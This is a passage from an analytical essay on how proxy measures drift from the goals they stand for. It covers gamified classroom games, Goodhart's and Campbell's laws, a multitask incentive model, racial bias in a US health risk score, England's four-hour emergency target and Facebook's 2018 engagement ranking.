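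The designers could raise the bonus to 8, which would outweigh even this loss. But two friends could then write trivial one-line dance moves and keep borrowing each other's. If each exchange takes a tenth as long as real help, they can make ten while another player helps one classmate. Each friend would earn 80 bonus points and the other player 8, though neither friend would have learned anything. Lowering the bonus does not solve the problem. At 1.5 points, real help brings a net gain of half a point, while ten exchanges in the same time bring a net gain of 14.

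The rule rewards a worthless exchange as much as a useful one. Limiting how often the same two players can reward each other would reduce the gain, though a larger group of friends could get around the limit. Flanagan and colleagues mention no such limit in RAPUNSEL, but they also do not report that anyone abused the scoring.

### Sabotage, and help that breaks the rules

When players compete for places, they can gain by harming a rival as well as by refusing to help. Celik (2025), in *The Investigation of Lusory Attitudes of Students in Educational Games*, observed this when two sixth-grade classes competed at "running dictation", a spelling and pronunciation exercise. A teacher hung ten sentences far apart on walls around the school garden. In each pair of pupils, one ran to a sentence, memorized it and ran back to dictate it to the other. The first pair to finish correctly would earn 10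 points and the others 7, 4 and 2, and the winners would also receive a prize. A pair in second place could therefore gain 3 points and the prize by going faster or by slowing the leaders down.

One runner blocked an opponent's path. Another pupil moved a sentence so that the other pairs would struggle to find it, and one tried to make a word illegible with a pen. Pupils reported their opponents' offences to the teacher but ignored those of their own side. The losers refused to accept the result, blamed their partners, and called for another contest so that they could take revenge.

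Several of the offences were attempts to help. A runner whose partner was struggling took the paper and wrote the sentence himself, and a spectator corrected a runner's pronunciation. Positive interdependence makes people want their partners to score, but not necessarily to learn. Here, the shared score gave partners reason to help each other even in ways that defeated the purpose of a spelling exercise.

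The study shows that such behaviour can happen, but not how common it is or how much the points contributed to it. Only eight pupils competed, and Celik chose them with their teachers' help for their high marks and competitiveness, to bring out the desire to win. The two classes already disliked each other, their classmates were cheering from the side, and no comparison group played the same game without points or a prize. Celik also left out the data on the game's educational benefits, so readers cannot tell from the list of offences whether the exercise was worthwhile overall.

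Contests between pairs can go much better. In John Tauer and Judith Harackiewicz's 2004 experiments with basketball free throws, which Celik cites, participants enjoyed themselves most when they cooperated with a partner to beat another pair, and in some of the experiments they also scored better. One difference may be that an opponent can do little to sabotage a free throw, whereas all of Celik's pairs depended on the same ten sentences hanging on the walls.

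### Putting close rivals on the same team

Featherstone and Habgood (2018) tried to keep the excitement of competition while removing its harmful effects. Their phone app, UniCraft, was for undergraduates on a programming course at Sheffield Hallam University in England. Students earned credits for attending classes, completing tutorials or asking good questions, and spent them on equipment for a cartoon warrior. The credits had no effect on their grades, and taking part was optional.

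In the app's battle game, each student's warrior fought waves of undead monsters alongside the warriors of the two students closest in rank. All three students earned credits if they survived longer than before. Players could catch floating hearts to restore the weakest warrior's health. Better-equipped partners helped a student's own warrior last longer, so students benefited from the success of the people they would have most reason not to help on an ordinary leaderboard. The app still ranked students and let them compare their progress with everyone else's.

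Twenty-six of the 38 students on the course volunteered for the 12-week study. One group used the app for the first six weeks and the other for the last six. The first group had the battle game only in its last three weeks with the app, and the second group only in its first three. With the battle game switched on, recorded activity in the app was 305% higher in the first group and 207% higher in the second, though the second difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Featherstone and Habgood report an overall increase of 217%, but their event counts for the two groups add up to an increase of about 250%.

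In either case, the increase in app use was large, but some of it may have come from students playing the battle game. Featherstone and Habgood wanted students to engage more with their course, which app use doesn't directly measure, and they acknowledge that they measured neither attainment nor intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. The participants were also studying games, and three weeks is not long enough for the novelty to wear off.

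Some students did cheat, by claiming credits for the same tutorial exercises repeatedly. Staff had no time to check every exercise, so students could certify for themselves that they had finished one. The designers had assumed that nobody would bother to cheat for credits with no value outside the game. They noticed the spike in claims within hours, fixed the loophole and removed the credits. One student admitted in an interview that he had "claimed everything straight away". Of the three students whose records the paper examines in detail, he spent by far the most time on battles.

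His case does not fit the idea that people cheat out of boredom. Featherstone and Habgood suggest that highly motivated players may also cheat to speed up their progress, so a more attractive game could produce more cheating. The team design does not protect against this, since false credits buy real equipment that also benefits the cheat's partners. But the student also said that he had used the lists of exercises to see what he should be doing, so the app may have helped him organize his work even while he was entering false information.

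### Leaderboards and learning

Hanus and Fox (2015), whose results Featherstone and Habgood cite as a warning about competition, looked at learning more directly. They compared two university courses with the same curriculum, only one of which had a leaderboard and badges, and surveyed 71 students four times over a 16-week semester. Students on the course with the game elements became less motivated and less satisfied over time than the others. They also scored lower in the final exam, and Hanus and Fox linked these lower scores statistically to lower intrinsic motivation.

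This result is more worrying than UniCraft's cheating because it concerns what students learned. But each condition was a whole course, so other differences between the two classes may explain part of the gap. The course also introduced the leaderboard and badges together. Students might have disliked being ranked, or they might have lost interest because of the rewards themselves, which can happen without competition.

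Other experiments have found no such harm. Elisa Mekler and colleagues asked people to write descriptive tags for images, and found that points, levels and leaderboards led participants to produce more tags without reducing their intrinsic motivation. *Gamification Absolved?* (2014), a commentary on a study with a similar finding, cautions that the result can depend on how researchers measure motivation. When rewards undermine people's interest, the effect is weaker in what people report than in what they choose to do when they are free to stop, so a questionnaire could miss some of the damage.

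These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Tagging images is a short task in which more output is roughly what the organizer wants, and UniCraft's main measure was also a count of activity. An exam, by contrast, tests what students have understood after months of work. A leaderboard could make students do more of whatever earns points but leave them less interested in the subject by the end of term.

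Game elements seem to help learning somewhat. *The Gamification of Learning*, a 2020 meta-analysis by Michael Sailer and Lisa Homner, found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation for knowledge and thinking skills. The benefits for motivation and behaviour were smaller, and less stable when the analysis included only the more rigorous studies. For behaviour, such as how well students performed a practical task, combining competition with collaboration worked particularly well. Deutsch's more successful groups and the free-throw contests between pairs combined the two, but so did Celik's school garden. Putting players in teams is evidently not enough if they can win by hiding the other team's sentences, as they could in the garden.

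## How a measure comes apart from the value it stands for

Finished books, borrowed dance moves and completed tutorials all stand in for something a teacher cares about more. Social scientists studied how such measures go wrong long before programming games awarded points, and laws about the problem are named after two of them.

In the early 1970s the Bank of England hoped to control the growth of money using a pattern in past data that linked the money people held to their incomes and to interest rates. The pattern soon broke down. In a 1975 paper, later reprinted in a book as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it to control events. His remark became known as *Goodhart's law*, though the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's broader wording is now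 better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s from American attempts to evaluate social programmes. According to *Campbell's law*, the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, a Soviet nail factory made the largest nails it could when planners judged it by the weight of its output, and the smallest when they judged it by the number of nails.

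Goodhart's remark is about a measure losing information. Campbell's law also covers damage to the activity being measured, which does not always follow. If pupils in the reading programme logged books they had never opened but otherwise read as before, the school would learn less from the tally, but the pupils' reading would be no worse. When pupils abandon novels for thin books, both Goodhart's remark and Campbell's law apply.

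In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases of what he called "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". Universities hope that professors will teach well but promote them mainly for research. Kerr also compared American soldiers in two wars. In the Second World War, soldiers generally went home when the war was won, so they had a personal reason to help win it. In Vietnam, they went home after a fixed tour of duty, so their best plan was to stay out of danger until then.

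Rewarding A while hoping for B is not always a mistake. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied that modern organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals. For instance, a university that wants both research and teaching might pay only for research because it expects most professors to put some effort into teaching anyway.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

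Goodhart's law is a warning, not an explanation. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy can stop tracking a goal once people rely on it:

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. A basketball team that picks players by height alone, to use an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will miss better players who are slightly shorter.
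- *Extremal*: the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Long answers may tend to be good because well-informed people have more to say, yet selecting for length just yields longer answers, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out.
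- *Adversarial*: people with aims of their own exploit the proxy. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Several of these failures often happen together. A pupil who picks thin books raises the count without reading more, which is a causal failure. It is also an adversarial failure because he does it to win a prize.

The regressional kind is unavoidable with any imperfect measure, but it is often mild. Suppose a test score is the sum of a pupil's ability and her luck, both of which follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount. Pupils who score 10 points above the mean are then, on average, only 5 points above it in ability. A school that took the marks at face value would overestimate its top scorers, but it would still be right to prefer them to pupils with lower marks.

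The strength of Goodhart's law depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that bell-curve errors produce only a weak form of the law, like the one in this example. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the law becomes strong, and among the very highest scores a higher score goes with a *lower* value of the goal. Suppose pupils read between 5 and 15 books each and a careless clerk occasionally types an extra zero. Most of the list is accurate, but the entries at the top, such as 60 and 80, are all typing errors, so a school that gave its prize to the highest entry would be rewarding a mistake. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that are not independent of the goal.

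### Dividing effort between two tasks

Even a perfectly accurate measure can also do harm if it covers only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with an American dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill the basic skills that the tests covered.

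A simplified version of their model shows how the opponents could be right. A teacher puts effort *e*₁ into basic skills, which the school measures, and effort *e*₂ into curiosity, which it does not. She cares about both and values each unit of effort on either task at *m*. The school adds a bonus of *w* for each unit of *e*₁. Her effort costs her ½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) + *k*·*e*₁·*e*₂. The first term makes each task more tiring the more of it she does. If *k* is positive, the second term means that work on one task also makes the other more tiring.

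She keeps adding effort to each task until one more unit would cost her as much as it brings in:

*m* + *w* = *e*₁ + *k*·*e*₂ (basic skills)

*m* = *e*₂ + *k*·*e*₁ (curiosity)

Solving the two equations together gives her choice, as long as neither effort comes out negative:

*e*₁ = (*m* + *w* − *k*·*m*) / (1 − *k*²)

*e*₂ = (*m* − *k*·(*m* + *w*)) / (1 − *k*²)

The table compares two teachers at *m* = 1, one whose tasks compete (*k* = 0.5) and one whose tasks help each other (*k* = −0.5).

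| Bonus *w* | Basic skills, tasks compete | Curiosity, tasks compete | Basic skills, tasks help | Curiosity, tasks help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

When the tasks compete, a bonus of 1 triples the teacher's effort on basic skills and ends her work on curiosity. She cares about curiosity as much as before, but she now tires herself out on basic skills to earn the bonus, and working on curiosity as well would take more effort than it is worth to her. An official who saw only the test results would conclude that the bonus had worked.

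The teacher's total effort has risen from 1.33 to 2, so the pupils are even better off if a unit of each kind of teaching does them equal good. Each unit of bonus adds 1.33 units of work on basic skills and removes 0.67 units of work on curiosity. The pupils therefore lose only if a unit of work on curiosity is worth more than twice as much to them as a unit of work on basic skills. If they need both, so that the benefit is the product of the two efforts, a bonus of 0.25 is best and a bonus of 1 gives them no benefit.

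Holmstrom and Milgrom reached a starker result by assuming that the tasks draw on a single pool of attention (*k* = 1) and that people will do some work without a bonus because they enjoy it up to a point. In their example of a builder renovating a house, the owner can easily check whether he finishes on time, but not whether he is careful and gives good advice, and the job is worthless without that care. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all the builder's attention away from the care, so the owner does best to pay a fixed price. This holds even though punctuality is easy to measure, and even if the builder does not mind financial risk.

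The conclusion changes if the tasks help each other. A teacher who explains fractions clearly may find it easier to get a class curious about them, and then the bonus raises both kinds of effort, as in the right-hand columns of the table. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise found that the more the measured task helps the other, the stronger the case for rewarding it. If *k* is zero, the bonus does not affect curiosity.

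The model also assumes that the bonus doesn't change the teacher's own motive, though rewards sometimes do. It assumes that one person has to do both jobs, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another where possible. It also leaves out fraud, such as the case they mention of a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

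Some business practices fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. In the electronics industry, Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein had found that the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff, rather than independent agents, was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. The theory also implies weaker bonuses for employed staff, whose other work, such as keeping customers loyal, is hard to count. But this evidence about how companies organize themselves does not directly show that stronger bonuses would have made the sales staff neglect their customers.

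### A proxy that was wrong from the start

A proxy can be inaccurate from the start, or it can become inaccurate because people react to it. One way to tell which has happened is to imagine keeping the measure secret. If it would still mislead, it was flawed from the start, but if it would be accurate, people's reactions are the cause. Both problems can occur in one system, as may have happened with the points Facebook began giving to comments and shares in 2018.

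A proxy can mislead people even when nobody games it, and one well-documented case comes from the care of seriously ill patients in the United States. Health systems there run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products, drawing on its predictions for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, along with their medical records and costs.

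The software used a year of insurance data, leaving out race, to produce a risk score that actually predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The score was fair to both groups as a prediction of cost. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were less healthy than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia.

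This happened because the health system spent about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to possible causes such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own prejudices. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the software's makers had overlooked an additional cause, since cost depends on how easily a patient gets treatment as well as on illness. Predicting cost more accurately would therefore not have made the software fairer.

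To estimate how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's most quoted result, but the simulation relies on how ill patients turned out to be, which no hospital knows in advance.

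A second experiment is closer to what a manufacturer could do. The team trained three new models on the same data and by the same method, changing only the *label*, the outcome that each model learned to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the model trained on total cost, but for more of the illness.

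There were reasons to choose cost. Bills are easy to count, the programmes were partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading products by how well they predicted cost. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

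Unlike in the reading programme, the harm here did not require any patient or doctor to pursue a reward, so this is not unintended value drift in the full sense. The closest thing to an incentive was in the software's training, which favoured whatever predicted bills most accurately.

Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, reported that the manufacturer, Optum, publicly called the study's conclusions "misleading", arguing that health systems use much more than cost to select patients. They do, but at this hospital the doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%, and it would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked people at random from those with similar scores.

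The study drew attention well beyond one company. The researchers offered other organizations free help removing bias from their algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a publication of the foundation that funded the study. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts that in 2020 Congress asked a federal health research agency to review how health care algorithms use race and ethnicity.

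Later researchers have used the case to test ways of finding and fixing biased labels. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses it to examine which facts about patients a model should include when its label is biased. More information can make such a model worse. For instance, if a model learns that people who live far from a clinic have lower bills, it will predict cost more accurately and may then overlook ill people who cannot easily get there. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for identifying the biased label from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. The method requires someone to suggest a better label for comparison, and in this case researchers already knew of one.

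### A target that people learned to meet

England's four-hour standard for emergency departments began with a much better measure. In 2000 the government announced that, by the end of 2004, no patient should spend more than four hours there before being admitted, transferred or discharged. It later required this for 98% of patients, and in 2010 a new government lowered the figure to 95%. Patients dislike waiting and some come to harm while they wait, so the time they spend there is close to what the policy was meant to reduce.

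Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), cite official figures showing that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. But they also report that some hospitals produced good figures by bringing in extra staff and cancelling operations while the government was measuring performance. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours of coming inside.

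If a hospital kept a patient in an ambulance outside so that the clock started later, it would report a shorter wait, even though the patient might have waited just as long. The ambulance crew would also be stuck in the car park instead of answering calls. The reported time was a reasonable guide to how long patients waited until hospitals had a reason to change when the clock started. This fits both Goodhart's law and Campbell's law.

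The four-hour limit also created an incentive that a simple average would not have. A doctor might have two patients ready to move to a ward and only one free bed. One patient has waited three hours and fifty minutes, and the other six hours. Moving the first avoids a breach of the standard, but moving the second does not improve the hospital's figures because that patient has already waited more than four hours. A doctor trying to meet the target may therefore move the first patient, even though the second has waited longer.

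Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied the effects of the four-hour target in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018). Hospital records showed an unusual number of patients leaving the emergency department just before the four-hour mark. The researchers compared this spike with the smooth pattern expected without a target to estimate how the policy had changed the treatment of affected patients. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people, some of whom they would otherwise have sent home. Admission stops the clock, so a department under pressure can meet the target by sending a patient to a ward before anyone is sure she needs to be there.

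Yet Gruber and colleagues also estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by about 14%. They found signs that the faster care, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives. Their estimates depend on how well they reconstructed the pattern that would have occurred without the target, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that hospitals merely manipulated the figures.

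### Whether large systems can do without targets

A teacher can learn which of her 30 pupils love reading by talking to them, but a health minister cannot judge more than a hundred hospitals that way, and neither can the taxpayers who fund them. Manheim (2020) writes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that metrics are useful for measuring systems and motivating people, although careless use can undermine the original goal. An organization without metrics still has to decide whom to promote and where to send money, and it may end up rewarding whoever best impresses the boss.

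Campbell did not want governments to stop counting things. He thought some indicators, such as the census and the American cost-of-living index, had proved relatively resistant to distortion, and that researchers should find out why. He also hoped that using several imperfect measures together would help, though he acknowledged that others doubted it.

The strongest evidence that a target can work as intended comes from another part of the English health service. After 2000 the government set falling limits on waits for planned operations, published hospitals' results, and threatened to dismiss managers who missed the targets. Scotland also had a publicly funded health service but did not put its hospitals under the same pressure. Carol Propper and colleagues compared the two countries in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010). They found that the targets reduced waiting times in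 England, with no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or that patients left hospital in worse health.

Under the two-task model, we would expect this result if shortening waits did not compete much with treating people well. Extra money and staff could also explain it, by making it easier to do both. But Propper and colleagues could only look for neglect in what hospitals recorded, so they could not rule out a loss of qualities such as kindness or patience.

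Some hospitals also manipulated the waiting-time targets. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine hospital trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting the records of nearly 6,000 patients. But a patient waiting for a new hip knows whether she has had the operation, and auditors can compare the list with her medical records. A similar check would not have exposed the problem with the American risk scores, because the hospital's bills were correct.

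## Facebook's 2018 ranking change, and when a known effect stops being unintended

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed, the personal scroll of posts where users spend most of their time on the site, would favour "meaningful social interactions". The company wanted people to have more contact with friends and family. Within a year its own researchers were warning that the new ranking rewarded outrage, but managers left much of it in place for years. Unlike the reading programme, this case raises the question of whether an effect can still be unintended once the people in charge know about it.

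Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that became public in 2021 through Frances Haugen, a former employee. Hagey and Horwitz reported on them for the Wall Street Journal in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, and Metz did so for CNN in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The journalists chose what to quote, so the record is partial, but it includes memos that researchers wrote for colleagues rather than the public.

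### Two reasons for one change

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a way to improve people's well-being. Research suggested that passively watching videos and reading professionally made posts was worse for people than interacting with one another. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but that the time they did spend would be more valuable.

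Staff also had a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Some employees feared that users might eventually leave. One employee gave both reasons in an internal training video, saying that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn its users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

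At launch the two aims seemed compatible. A friend's comment on your photo might make you feel closer to her and also bring you back to the site the next day. Zuckerberg was willing to let people spend somewhat less time on Facebook, which is evidence that he meant what he said about well-being. The evidence is fairly weak, because the company was mainly worried about comments and original posts, which the change was supposed to increase.

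### What the points rewarded

Facebook's new formula was a form of *engagement-based ranking*, which orders posts by how likely a user is to click, comment, share or linger. According to an internal note that Metz quotes, staff had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. They asked over 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also ran experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts each kind of feedback would lead people to write.

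The final scale for the first half of 2018 was:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. The company could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the people interacting only belonged to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers. (Hagey and Horwitz's version of the list gives an RSVP 30 points.)

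Suppose a woman posts a holiday photo and 100 friends like it. If the multiplier for friends is 1, the photo scores 100 points. A stranger's post about immigration gets 20 significant comments and 10 angry reactions, all from people who do not know its author. It scores (20 × 30 + 10 × 5) × 0.3, or 195 points. That is almost twice the photo's score, though fewer than a third as many people responded.

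This sum only illustrates the weights, because the real system used predictions of what people would do. But applying the weights to predictions produces the same imbalance. A 2% chance that you will write a significant comment on a friend's post is worth 0.6 points, more than a 50% chance that you will like it.

Points on the scale also didn't depend on what a comment said. "Congratulations, she looks just like you" and "You should be ashamed of yourself" both have six words, so each would earn 30 points. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to CNN that the note did not mention asking users about the content of posts or the comments they might leave on other people's posts.

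The survey found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. The multipliers reflected this, but could not outweigh the thirtyfold difference between a comment and a like. A stranger's significant comment was still worth 9 points, as much as likes from nine friends. Many users also placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw the resulting conversation as one between the resharer and the resharer's friends, but a reshare without text was still worth five times as much as a like.

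The experiments may help to explain such choices. They measured how much more people posted after receiving feedback, and the company needed more posts for commercial reasons. A kind of feedback can increase posting without being especially meaningful, so the commercial aim probably influenced the weights as well as the decision to adopt them.

The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* dates the fivefold weight for reactions to 2017, before the 2018 change. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the 2018 change was no "sea change", since the company had already considered likes, comments and shares in its ranking. Some of the trouble might therefore have occurred without the new formula. At least one employee had anticipated the trouble. In a message that Nieman Lab (2021) reproduced from the Post's reporting, the employee asked, playing devil's advocate, whether a fivefold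 weight would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable content.

### What happened to the feed

The change did some of what Facebook wanted. It slowed the fall in comments, and more people used the site each day. According to one internal memo, content from close connections was more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than content from distant acquaintances.

Hagey and Horwitz say the time people spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz quotes a November 2019 research note that lists time spent looking at News Feeds among the measures that rose. The two newspaper accounts may cover different periods, or one may cover the whole platform and the other only the feed. If time in the feed did rise, users did not switch to the shorter, better visits that Zuckerberg had described.

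Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had become worse. These surveys came closest to measuring whether the change had achieved its stated aim, although a person can dislike her feed without being less happy.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that the ranking favoured divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list, about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had trouble getting people to read its articles on animals and self-care. Peretti had a business reason to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year.

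Facebook's researchers checked the complaint against their own data. In November 2018 they found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. They also looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites, and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. The memo's author warned that some publishers would take advantage of this "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing". But the finding is a correlation, and a story about a notorious crime may attract both angry comments and clicks under any ranking. The data show that negativity could bring publishers clicks, but not how many more it brought after January 2018.

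The best-known evidence about politics is weaker than people often assume. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what European political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and explicitly attributed this to the new algorithm. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid such attacks, but in the end "you use what works". Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

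These are the parties' own accounts. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and the reports mention no independent count of the party's posts before and after the change. A party that has turned nasty also has a reason to blame someone else. But the parties admitted to conduct that made them look bad, and the explanation they gave Facebook fits the way the ranking awarded points.

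Hagey and Horwitz also cite Constella Intelligence, a digital security firm, which found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. Spain was going through a constitutional crisis at the time, so nobody can tell from this figure how much the ranking contributed.

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. This is true, but the researchers had claimed only that the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to be more hostile than they would otherwise have been. Independent experiments that vary what people see in their feeds are better tests of how much a ranking matters.

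The case probably involved both kinds of drift. Facebook would have counted insults as meaningful interaction from the first day even if it had kept the weights secret. Publishers and political parties then learned what did well and produced more of it.

### Proposed fixes and their reception

Employees proposed several remedies. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Others later focused on "downstream MSI" (MSI stands for "meaningful social interactions"). This feature raised a post in your feed if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it, so a post could appear because it might start an argument among people you had never met.

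Early tests showed that reducing this feature for posts about health and civic matters limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. By her account of the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but did not think the company could "go broad", and would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

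The company reacted faster when its ranking drove users away. In April 2018 staff found that the new metric was reducing the number of daily Facebook users on Android phones in India. By the end of September they had identified 11 countries where the company balanced the metric with more recommended video. By contrast, about a year and a half passed between the November 2018 memo on outrage and the reduction for health and civic posts. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a drop in daily users is easier to detect than a coarser public debate, but it suggests that the company found the loss of users more urgent.

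Very high scores also weakened some of the existing safeguards. According to Nieman Lab, Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems classified as bad. This was a severe penalty for most posts, but a few had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top of the feed.

Facebook first cut the value of the angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5, then announced internally in September 2020 that it would be worth nothing. A planning document from July shows that staff had consulted the communications department about whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable", so concern for the company's reputation played some part. Company data scientists later found that after the cut, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active.

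This is the most encouraging result in the documents, because it suggests that the company had gained nothing measurable by rewarding anger in this way. But the change did not remove the larger reward for arguments. If the other weights stayed at their 2018 values, the post about immigration would drop only from 195 points to 180 and would still rank well above the holiday photo, because nearly all its points came from comments.

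In August 2021 Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Wall Street Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the company now thought the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. He also said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. That team included the data scientists who had proposed the fixes.

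### Whose intention counts

Whether the outrage was unintended depends on what Facebook intended. Facebook told the public that the changes were meant to improve well-being, and employees also heard falling engagement given as a reason. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, told the Journal that at a meeting in June 2018 Facebook gave Republican leaders a third reason, countering misinformation. Klenk's question about which of several designers determines a product's value is even harder to answer here, because one person can hold two of these aims at once.

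Facebook's public statement is not enough to establish what it intended, since a company can always announce a worthy purpose. But engagement was probably not its only real aim. A company that cared only about engagement would have had little reason to ask tens of thousands of people what they found meaningful, and its researchers would not have complained to one another, as one did in the November 2018 memo, that the incentives did not appear "aligned with our mission". If engagement had been the only aim, Facebook would resemble the publisher of very short books who sponsors a reading programme, and there would be no drift from its intentions.

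Decisions in which the two aims conflicted are more informative. Stepanov's 2020 proposal seems to have required such a decision, and Hagey and Horwitz interpret Zuckerberg's response as putting engagement first. His response is somewhat ambiguous, because he said he was protecting MSI, which was officially a measure of *meaningful* interaction. A manager could refuse to lower it because he sincerely believed he was defending people's friendships.

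By 2020, that belief was hard to justify. Users had told the company that their feeds were worse, and its researchers had told it that hostile comments were raising clicks. In early 2019 the ranking team had also judged MSI by whether it was still an effective way of "growing sessions", which is a commercial standard. A commercial motive is therefore the more plausible explanation for the 2020 decision, but this doesn't mean that well-being was a pretence in January 2018. An organization can launch a system for one mixture of reasons and keep it for another, so it makes sense to consider the intention behind each decision separately.

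On Kroes and van de Poel's account, the ranking more plausibly embodies engagement than well-being. Facebook designed it for both, but has evidence only that it raised engagement. The ranking would not embody outrage, because nobody designed it for that.

### Intending an effect and foreseeing it

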